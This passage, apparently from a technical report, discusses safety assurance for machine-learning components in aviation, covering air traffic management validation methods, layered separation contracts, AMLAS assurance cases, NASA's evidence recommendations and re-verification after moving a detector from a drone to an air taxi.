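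The calculation matters because the leading aircraft slows down first, so the one behind catches up. If the follower is 20 knots faster for 150 seconds, the gap shrinks by 0.83 nautical miles, so a controller who needs 4 miles at the end has to start with 4.83. An error of 5 knots in the predicted speed difference changes the final gap by about 0.2 miles.

A safety argument for such a tool can rest largely on safeguards outside the model. Existing rules set the minimum gap between aircraft, and the model only estimates how much extra space to add. Engineers can compare its predictions with thousands of past landings and add a buffer for the errors they find. The controller still watches the gap, and a pilot who gets too close to the aircraft ahead can abandon the landing. EUROCONTROL builds a separate model for each airport from that airport's weather and flight records, so it can reuse the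 process and technique but needs new evidence for each model.

Similar tools are at earlier stages. *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) presents a draft safety case, written as material for EASA's guidance, for a EUROCONTROL project that predicts climb and descent rates. International Airport Review reports that a Vienna controller who tried a runway-exit prediction tool in a simulation found it workable and acceptable.

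Controllers may also tolerate some kinds of error more than others. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* describes the SafeOPS project, which predicted abandoned landings. Controllers accepted that the tool would miss some, as long as its predictions carried 90 per cent confidence. That is hard to achieve for a rare event. Suppose pilots abandon three landings in 1,000 and the tool predicts two of those three. It can then give only about one false warning in 4,500 normal landings if nine out of ten warnings are to be right.

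This kind of argument is much weaker for a network that gives instructions. Engineers can check a speed prediction against the speed the aircraft flew. But if a network tells an aircraft to slow down, records of past traffic can't show what would have happened next, because in the records the aircraft didn't slow down. Engineers need to simulate how everyone would respond, including the other pilots and controllers.

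Another option is to assess the network as if it were a trainee. In Assurance Platform's teaching case, certified assessors grade the network on an adapted version of the training course for British controllers. Experienced people can then notice odd instructions. But a course designed for people may not test for mistakes that no person would make but a network might.

### How Europe validates new traffic concepts

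Europe has an established method for validating changes to air traffic management, the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). In its first stage, V1, a team defines the scope of a concept. In V2 it tests whether the concept is feasible, and in V3 it tries out prototypes together with the systems around them. Stages V4 to V6 cover the path into operation. Much of the evidence comes from real-time simulations, in which controllers handle simulated traffic moving at realistic speed.

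A critique in ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022) considers the method's fundamentals sound but notes that it was last updated in 2010, and warns that validation may miss problems "lurking below the surface" of new concepts. The method has mostly dealt with better procedures and aids for people in their existing jobs, whereas automation can change the jobs themselves. It also concentrates on V1 to V3, although a learned tool's performance may vary after it enters service. According to the bulletin, one real-time simulation can take months to prepare, run and report, while new concepts increasingly connect many systems and organisations.

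The last point is the strongest for learned traffic management. If a dangerous interaction arises once in 1,000 hours of traffic, a campaign of 40 one-hour simulations has only about a 4 per cent chance of including it. A computer can simulate thousands of hours overnight, but this requires a model of how controllers behave. Real-time simulations with people are the natural way to build and check that model, so both kinds of simulation are necessary.

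### Recent SESAR work on approving automation

SESAR's HUCAN project (September 2023 to February 2026, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking) looked for better ways to approve advanced automation. An early project paper by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, argues that the safety of a learned component depends on the other systems, the people and the conditions around it. Standard tools such as fault trees focus on parts that fail, so they can miss accidents in which every part works as designed. The paper concludes that authorities should approve highly automated systems for a specific use, which may differ from place to place.

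The project's final method, described by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, is a seven-step cycle that a team repeats as a design matures:

1. Set the scope and the criteria for acceptable performance.
2. Describe the people, the machines and how they work together.
3. List what can vary, from ordinary delays to rare failures.
4. Combine these into critical scenarios.
5. Assess each scenario for safety, workload, liability and other concerns.
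6. Weigh the results together and decide what to change in the design.
7. If the results are too uncertain to decide, improve the data or methods and assess again.

For a drone traffic service, the third step might list late departures, a controller who takes ten seconds longer than usual to respond, and a drone that doesn't share its position. The fourth step would put all three in the same minute. This method suits traffic better than a list of component failures because none of the three is a failure. But people have to think of the combinations, so the method would work best with an automated search like the one that found near collisions in ACAS Xa.

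There is still little evidence for the method. A group of experts that included EASA found it sound and useful, but developers had difficulty applying it and asked for practical instructions. HUCAN's toolbox also contains no methods for learning assurance, and the project found nothing in SESAR's framework that directly corresponds to EASA's learning assurance. A research team could therefore complete SESAR's process and only later discover that it lacks the records of data and training that EASA wants.

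The project suggests putting EASA's descriptions of operating conditions into the documents that SESAR projects already write, which would help here with little extra work. SESAR has begun revising its validation methods, partly because of AI. Lanzi and colleagues also warn against extending assurance methods for supervised learning to reinforcement learning, which most of the separation experiments above use.

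### Why safe aircraft do not add up to safe airspace

Tests of an avoidance system usually measure how likely a near collision is once two aircraft encounter each other. The number of encounters depends on the planning and tactical layers. If a new avoidance system halves the risk in each encounter but a new traffic service triples the number of encounters, near collisions become 50 per cent more common.

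The encounters may also involve more than two aircraft, whereas encounter models mostly describe pairs. An avoidance manoeuvre that is right for a pair can send a drone towards a third aircraft. The contradictory messages that Lee and colleagues found in ACAS Xa arose only with three aircraft, so testing with pairs would not have revealed them.

Engineers also cannot simply multiply the three layers' miss rates. If each layer misses one conflict in 100 and the misses are independent, one conflict in a million gets past all three. But all three may use the same satellite positions. If a positioning fault that defeats every layer is present in one conflict in 1,000, at least one in 1,000 gets through, a thousand times as many.

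### Agreements between the layers

One remedy is to write down what each layer assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. Many assumptions already exist in research papers. Aziz and Wei assume accurate positions and error-free communication, and rely on TCAS or ACAS X to prevent collisions that speed changes can't. A contract turns such assumptions into requirements that somebody has to meet. For example:

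| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Drones keep within 60 seconds of their plans | At most 20 drones in the zone |
| Tactical separation | At most 20 drones, positions correct to 10 metres, commands arrive within 3 seconds | A drone comes within 30 seconds of a collision at most once per 1,000 flight hours, and with only one other aircraft |
| Detect and avoid | One other aircraft, at least 30 seconds away | At most one such encounter in 100 becomes a near collision |

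Together, these figures allow one near collision per 100,000 flight hours. A team can test each layer against its own row, so nobody has to test every combination of software in the airspace. Companies can also keep their networks secret, as long as each shows that its drones meet the guarantee when other companies' drones behave within the agreed limits. EU law already takes a similar approach to firms that supply only data or software.

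The calculation holds only if the detect-and-avoid team measured its failure rate of one in 100 on conflicts that the tactical layer had failed to solve. The tactical layer solves the easy conflicts, so the rest tend to be hard, with late warnings or poor position data. A system that fails in one ordinary encounter in 100 may fail in one in five of these, which would raise the rate to one near collision per 5,000 hours. The team therefore needs a sample of these unsolved conflicts, and a new tactical network may leave different ones.

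The contract should also specify how an aircraft rejoins the traffic after an avoidance manoeuvre. Aziz and Wei's network controls only speed, while ACAS X can issue a climb advisory. After the climb, the aircraft may be at a height the tactical layer had not planned for.

Someone also has to check that the assumptions hold during operations. Suppose two providers serve the same zone and each admits up to 20 drones. If both admit 20, each is within its own limit, but the zone holds 40 drones, which form 780 pairs instead of 190, and the tactical layer's guarantee no longer applies. The limit must apply to the whole zone, and every provider must check a shared count before clearing a flight. That count will still miss uncooperative drones, so the limit must leave room for them.

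## Deciding what must be redone after a change

A contract between traffic layers records what each layer assumes about the others. Developers can likewise record the assumptions behind a single learned component in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the aircraft or the place changes, they can look up which parts of the argument relied on the old conditions.

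Suppose a company has a camera-based detector that warns a small drone about other aircraft over farmland. The company wants to use the same camera and frozen network on an air taxi in a city. The air taxi flies faster, buildings fill the background, and failing to detect an aircraft would endanger passengers.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

An assurance case starts from a broad claim, such as "the detector gives the drone enough time to avoid other aircraft". Developers split it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and they write down the assumptions behind each claim. Many use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing such arguments, in which assumptions and context have their own symbols. The drone's case might include these claims:

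| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 1,200 metres leaves enough time | Calculation and flight trials | Drone flies at 20 m/s, other aircraft at up to 60 m/s, avoidance takes 15 seconds |
| Detector finds at least 99% of aircraft by 1,200 metres | 300 test encounters without a miss | Farmland, light aeroplanes, daylight |
| Flight model behaves like the trained model | Comparison on the onboard computer | Same computer and software |
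| One miss in 100 encounters is acceptable | Safety assessment | Nobody on board, few encounters |

The air taxi flies at 60 metres per second, which raises the highest closing speed from 80 to 120 metres per second. At that speed, two aircraft close 1,800 metres in 15 seconds. The first claim no longer holds, and the second is no longer enough, because the detector has to find aircraft at 1,800 metres. In an image 4,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, a 10-metre wingspan covers about 29 pixels at 1,200 metres but only 19 at 1,800. An engineer who looked only at the test results could easily miss this, because they don't include the drone's speed.

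### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building such a case while developing a model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using a car's stop-sign detector.

In the first stage, developers set the scope by working out from the vehicle's safety requirements what the component has to do, whatever technology it uses. The stop-sign detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of frames once the car is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's top speed and worst braking performance, just as the drone's 1,200 metres depends on closing speed.

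In the second stage, developers turn these requirements into ones they can measure on a model. The example combines all three into an average precision score of at least 0.90, which the model must reach in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. A model could reach a combined score while breaking one of the original requirements, so the developers must also show that 0.90 is strict enough for all three.

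The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A separate team should collect and manage the data for final verification. The example requires pictures of every possible combination of the listed conditions, up to 1,728 in total. The pictures were taken in Germany with a different camera from the car's, but the car will drive in Britain. The developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, and argue that the two cameras perform similarly and have the same resolution. The camera argument is reasonable if they have measurements to support it. But removing foreign signs doesn't make German roadsides look like British ones, so the data would still need testing against British pictures.

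During training, the fourth stage, developers log each design decision and the reason for it. In the example, they start from the weights of a network that worked on an autonomous truck, because trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. This may shorten training, but the new model still has to pass its own tests.

The fifth stage is independent verification, which uses data chosen to include difficult cases and, where possible, formal proof. For the stop-sign detector, the developers would increase simulated fog until the score fell below 0.90, then check whether real fog could get that thick.

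In the last stage, deployment, developers record their assumptions about the computer, software, sensors and expected inputs, test the component on its real hardware, and keep checking the assumptions in service. When a team used AMLAS on a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, problems in use revealed hazards missing from the original analysis, so the team had to reconsider its first-stage work.

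### Copying an argument without its assumptions

AMLAS provides an argument diagram for each stage, with blanks for the details. One objection is that such diagrams make it easy to reuse an argument without checking its assumptions. The imagined company could replace "drone" with "air taxi" throughout and produce a convincing document that is still based on a closing speed of 80 metres per second.

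Paterson and colleagues accept that reusing arguments inappropriately can be dangerous. They respond that a diagram with blanks keeps only the general reasoning, so developers have to supply the facts about each new system.

This works only if developers put facts in the blanks. In the stop-sign example, the blank for the system description could contain just a document title, "System and architecture report 2.04". If the company enters the drone's report there, the diagram looks complete even though the speed is still wrong. Writing "closing speed up to 80 m/s" in the diagram would make the mistake much easier to see.

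A diagram also leaves out any condition that its designers didn't think of. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore intend their templates to guide developers' thinking, not to be filled in like forms. They ask developers to record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Some suggest that the claim is false, such as a flight on which the detector missed a helicopter. Others weaken the support for it, such as the discovery that all 300 test encounters took place over the same farm. The developers then add evidence or change the argument until they judge that the doubt no longer matters.

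This reply is better because a reviewer of the air taxi can start with the doubts that people raised about the drone. It still depends on someone raising those doubts, so it helps to involve people from outside the project, as Bloomfield and colleagues did in two workshops.

### NASA's list of evidence

An assurance case shows what each item of evidence is for, but developers also need to know which items to collect. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) at NASA listed them in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* to inform the FAA and the industry. The list covers networks that are trained on labelled examples and then frozen.

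| Kind of evidence | What it has to show | Example for the air taxi's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | The description of conditions is valid and complete | City backgrounds, helicopters, closing speeds up to 120 m/s |
| Requirements | They are correct, consistent and possible to meet | Detection by 1,800 metres |
| Data | They are representative, relevant, complete and accurate | Pictures of aircraft in front of buildings |
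| Performance | The measures follow from the safety objectives, and the model meets them | Misses per encounter, not per frame |
| Architecture | The parts around the model handle inputs it can't | A filter for unfamiliar pictures |
| Verification | The model and the whole system behave as required | A search for near collisions using the air taxi's motion |

Checking that the requirements can be met is especially useful after a change. Suppose the drone's rules allowed flights in visibility as low as 1,500 metres, which was enough for detection at 1,200. If the company copies that limit to the air taxi, its camera will have to detect aircraft at 1,800 metres, 300 metres beyond the visible range. Retraining can't solve this, so the company has to raise the minimum visibility, slow the air taxi down or add another sensor.

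Agogino and colleagues also help to diagnose distribution shift, in which conditions in use differ from those in the data. They trace unfamiliar inputs to three causes: the written conditions left something out, the developers collected the data badly, or the surrounding software failed to block an input the model was never meant to receive. Each cause needs a different repair, so adding more training pictures may not fix the problem.

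The list doesn't state how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. Agogino and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not spell out how the evidence supports assurance, and that nobody had yet applied all their suggestions to one real function. Developers therefore also need an assurance case to show which claims each item supports.

### From differences to a list of work

With the assumptions written down, a company can work through a change in order:

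1. List what differs in the vehicle, sensor, processor, place, traffic, human role and safety target.
2. Find the assumptions that each difference breaks, and every claim that rests on them.
3. Mark each item of evidence as kept, rechecked or lost.
4. Retest, re-prove or retrain as needed.
5. If the weights change, go back to the first step, because a retrained network is a new difference.

The detector is now on a vehicle that is faster and manoeuvres differently. The camera is the same, but vibration at its new mounting could blur the pictures. The network runs on a new computer. The vehicle flies over a city instead of farmland, meets helicopters as well as light aeroplanes, and has a pilot on board instead of a remote one. The new safety assessment allows one miss in 1,000 encounters instead of one in 100.

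In the next table, "kept" evidence still supports its claim. "Rechecked" evidence might still support it, and the company can find out by repeating or updating a check. "Lost" evidence can't support the air taxi's claim, although it remains valid for the drone.

| Evidence from the drone | What it depends on | Status | Work for the air taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory measurements of the camera | Camera | Kept | None |
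| Records of data and training | Frozen weights | Kept | None, unless the company retrains |
| Sharpness of pictures in flight | Mounting and vibration | Rechecked | Short test flight |
| Comparison of trained and flight models | Computer and software | Rechecked | Run the old test pictures on the new computer |
| Proofs about small pixel changes | Weights and arithmetic | Rechecked | Run the solver on the converted network |
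| Description of operating conditions | Place, traffic, speed | Rechecked | Review every row and add city conditions |
| 300 encounters without a miss | Place, traffic, range, target | Lost | 3,000 city encounters without a miss by 1,800 metres |
| False alarm rate | Background | Lost | Measure it over the city |
| Simulated avoidance manoeuvres | Aircraft motion and pilot | Lost | Simulate the air taxi and its pilot |
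| Safety assessment | Vehicle and people at risk | Lost | New assessment |

The order of the work affects its cost. If the detector misses five of the first 100 city encounters, the company should retrain it before paying for 3,000, because those would have to be repeated with the new weights. Retraining may also make the network worse over farmland even if it improves over the city, so the company can no longer rely on the old farmland results if the air taxi will fly there too.

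Developers can't trace a changed requirement to particular weights, so Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more testing, including regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find anything that has got worse. They also suggest first using a changed system in a limited role. For example, the air taxi's detector could begin as an aid to a pilot who keeps looking out of the window.

### The same network on a new computer

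Under EASA's guidance, earlier certification does not automatically carry over to a new computer, even when the weights stay the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the same applies to a change in the development environment.

The company can keep some evidence if an analysis of the change supports it. Suppose the company runs 10,000 old test pictures on both computers and the answers agree on 9,990. The error rates on those pictures can then differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The company should still look at the ten disagreements, because they might all involve distant aircraft.

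Comparing the outputs of the old and new computers doesn't reveal a change in timing. If the new computer takes half a second longer to report another aircraft, the two aircraft can come 60 metres closer in that time.

For software changes, Paterson and colleagues want developers to show that a newer version of a library is compatible with the old one. In their stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter library that stores weights less precisely, so the developers rerun the verification on that computer. Agogino and colleagues say the test data for the converted model should include real pictures as far as possible, because a model can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors.

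### Measuring how far an old model still holds

Engineers can often tell that a change affects a claim, but not by how much. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to calculate the effect for systems that steer by camera. They verify safety using a model with stated uncertainty, then use data from the new environment to estimate whether that model still holds.

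The first step is to divide the system's possible states into cells and measure how the network behaves in each. One cell for the aircraft detector might contain all aircraft 1,200 to 1,300 metres away. Suppose the company takes one frame from each of 200 farmland encounters and the detector misses the aircraft in ten. The measured miss rate is 5 per cent, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 2.4 to 9.0 per cent. A program combines these ranges with the control rule and the equations of motion to build an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

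For the second step, a program called a model checker picks the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. It calculates the lowest chance, 1 − β, that the system meets its safety requirement. If the ranges contain all the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α, then

P[ P(safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability concerns what happens on a flight. The outer one allows for the chance that the test data were misleading.

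The third step uses counts from the new environment. Suppose the detector misses *m* aircraft in *n* city frames. If every miss rate was equally plausible beforehand, the plausibility of a rate *p* is now proportional to

*p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *m*)

The share of this distribution that lies within the old range is the confidence, 1 − γ, that the range still holds in that cell. (With more than two possible results per cell, the method uses a Dirichlet distribution, which works in the same way.) For 200 city frames and the range of 2.4 to 9.0 per cent, the results would be:

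| Misses in the city | Confidence that the old range holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Under 1% |
| 10 | About 96% |
| 20 | About 27% |
| 30 | Under 1% |

Low confidence can also result from an improvement. In the first row, the detector misses nothing, which is so much better than before that the old range no longer describes it. Small samples also lower the confidence. With one miss in 20 frames, the measured rate is again 5 per cent, but the confidence is only about 48 per cent.

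If the old model holds everywhere with confidence 1 − γ, the safety figure carries over:

P[ P(safe in the new environment) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

Peper and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems, neither an aircraft. In the first, an agent crosses a square to a goal without hitting barriers, using noisy estimates of the goal's position. The researchers divided the square into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each. The model checker guaranteed a success probability of at least 69 per cent from the far corner and 84 per cent from a point near the goal. The guarantee is sensitive to cell size. In a separate comparison, halving the cell width from 1 unit raised it from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent.

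The researchers then added a constant error to the estimates. Four data sets from the unchanged environment had confidences of 0.65 to 0.78, while ten from changed environments all had zero. The separation is clear, but the changes were large enough to cut the agent's success rate from 100 per cent to about 50 per cent or less. The researchers left out smaller changes because they couldn't classify them conclusively. An air taxi company would probably notice such a large drop without this method, and would need the method most for the smaller changes.

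The second system is a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill. A network estimates its position from noisy pictures. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top was 0.9991 from two starting points, but at both the car was already near the top and moving at or close to full speed. The validation pictures had the same noise level as the original ones, so this case did not test a change of environment.

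The 1 − γ in the guarantee also requires the old ranges to hold in every cell at once, whereas the confidences of 0.65 to 0.78 are for the median cell. If the cells are independent, the probability that all the ranges hold is the product of the cells' confidences. Even 576 cells with a confidence of 0.99 each would give only about 0.3 per cent. Peper and colleagues report the median because cells with few data make the worst-case figure very low. Nearly half the cells could have a confidence of zero without changing the median, and those could be the cells just before a collision.

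The median can therefore warn that conditions have changed, but it doesn't prove that the old safety figure still applies. The separate results for each cell are more useful to the air taxi company because they could show, for instance, that the old ranges fit aircraft against the sky but not aircraft in front of buildings. The company would then know where to collect more pictures. It would calculate new ranges from the city data and run the model checker again. It has to rerun the model checker in any case, because the air taxi's speed changes the equations of motion even where the detector works as before.
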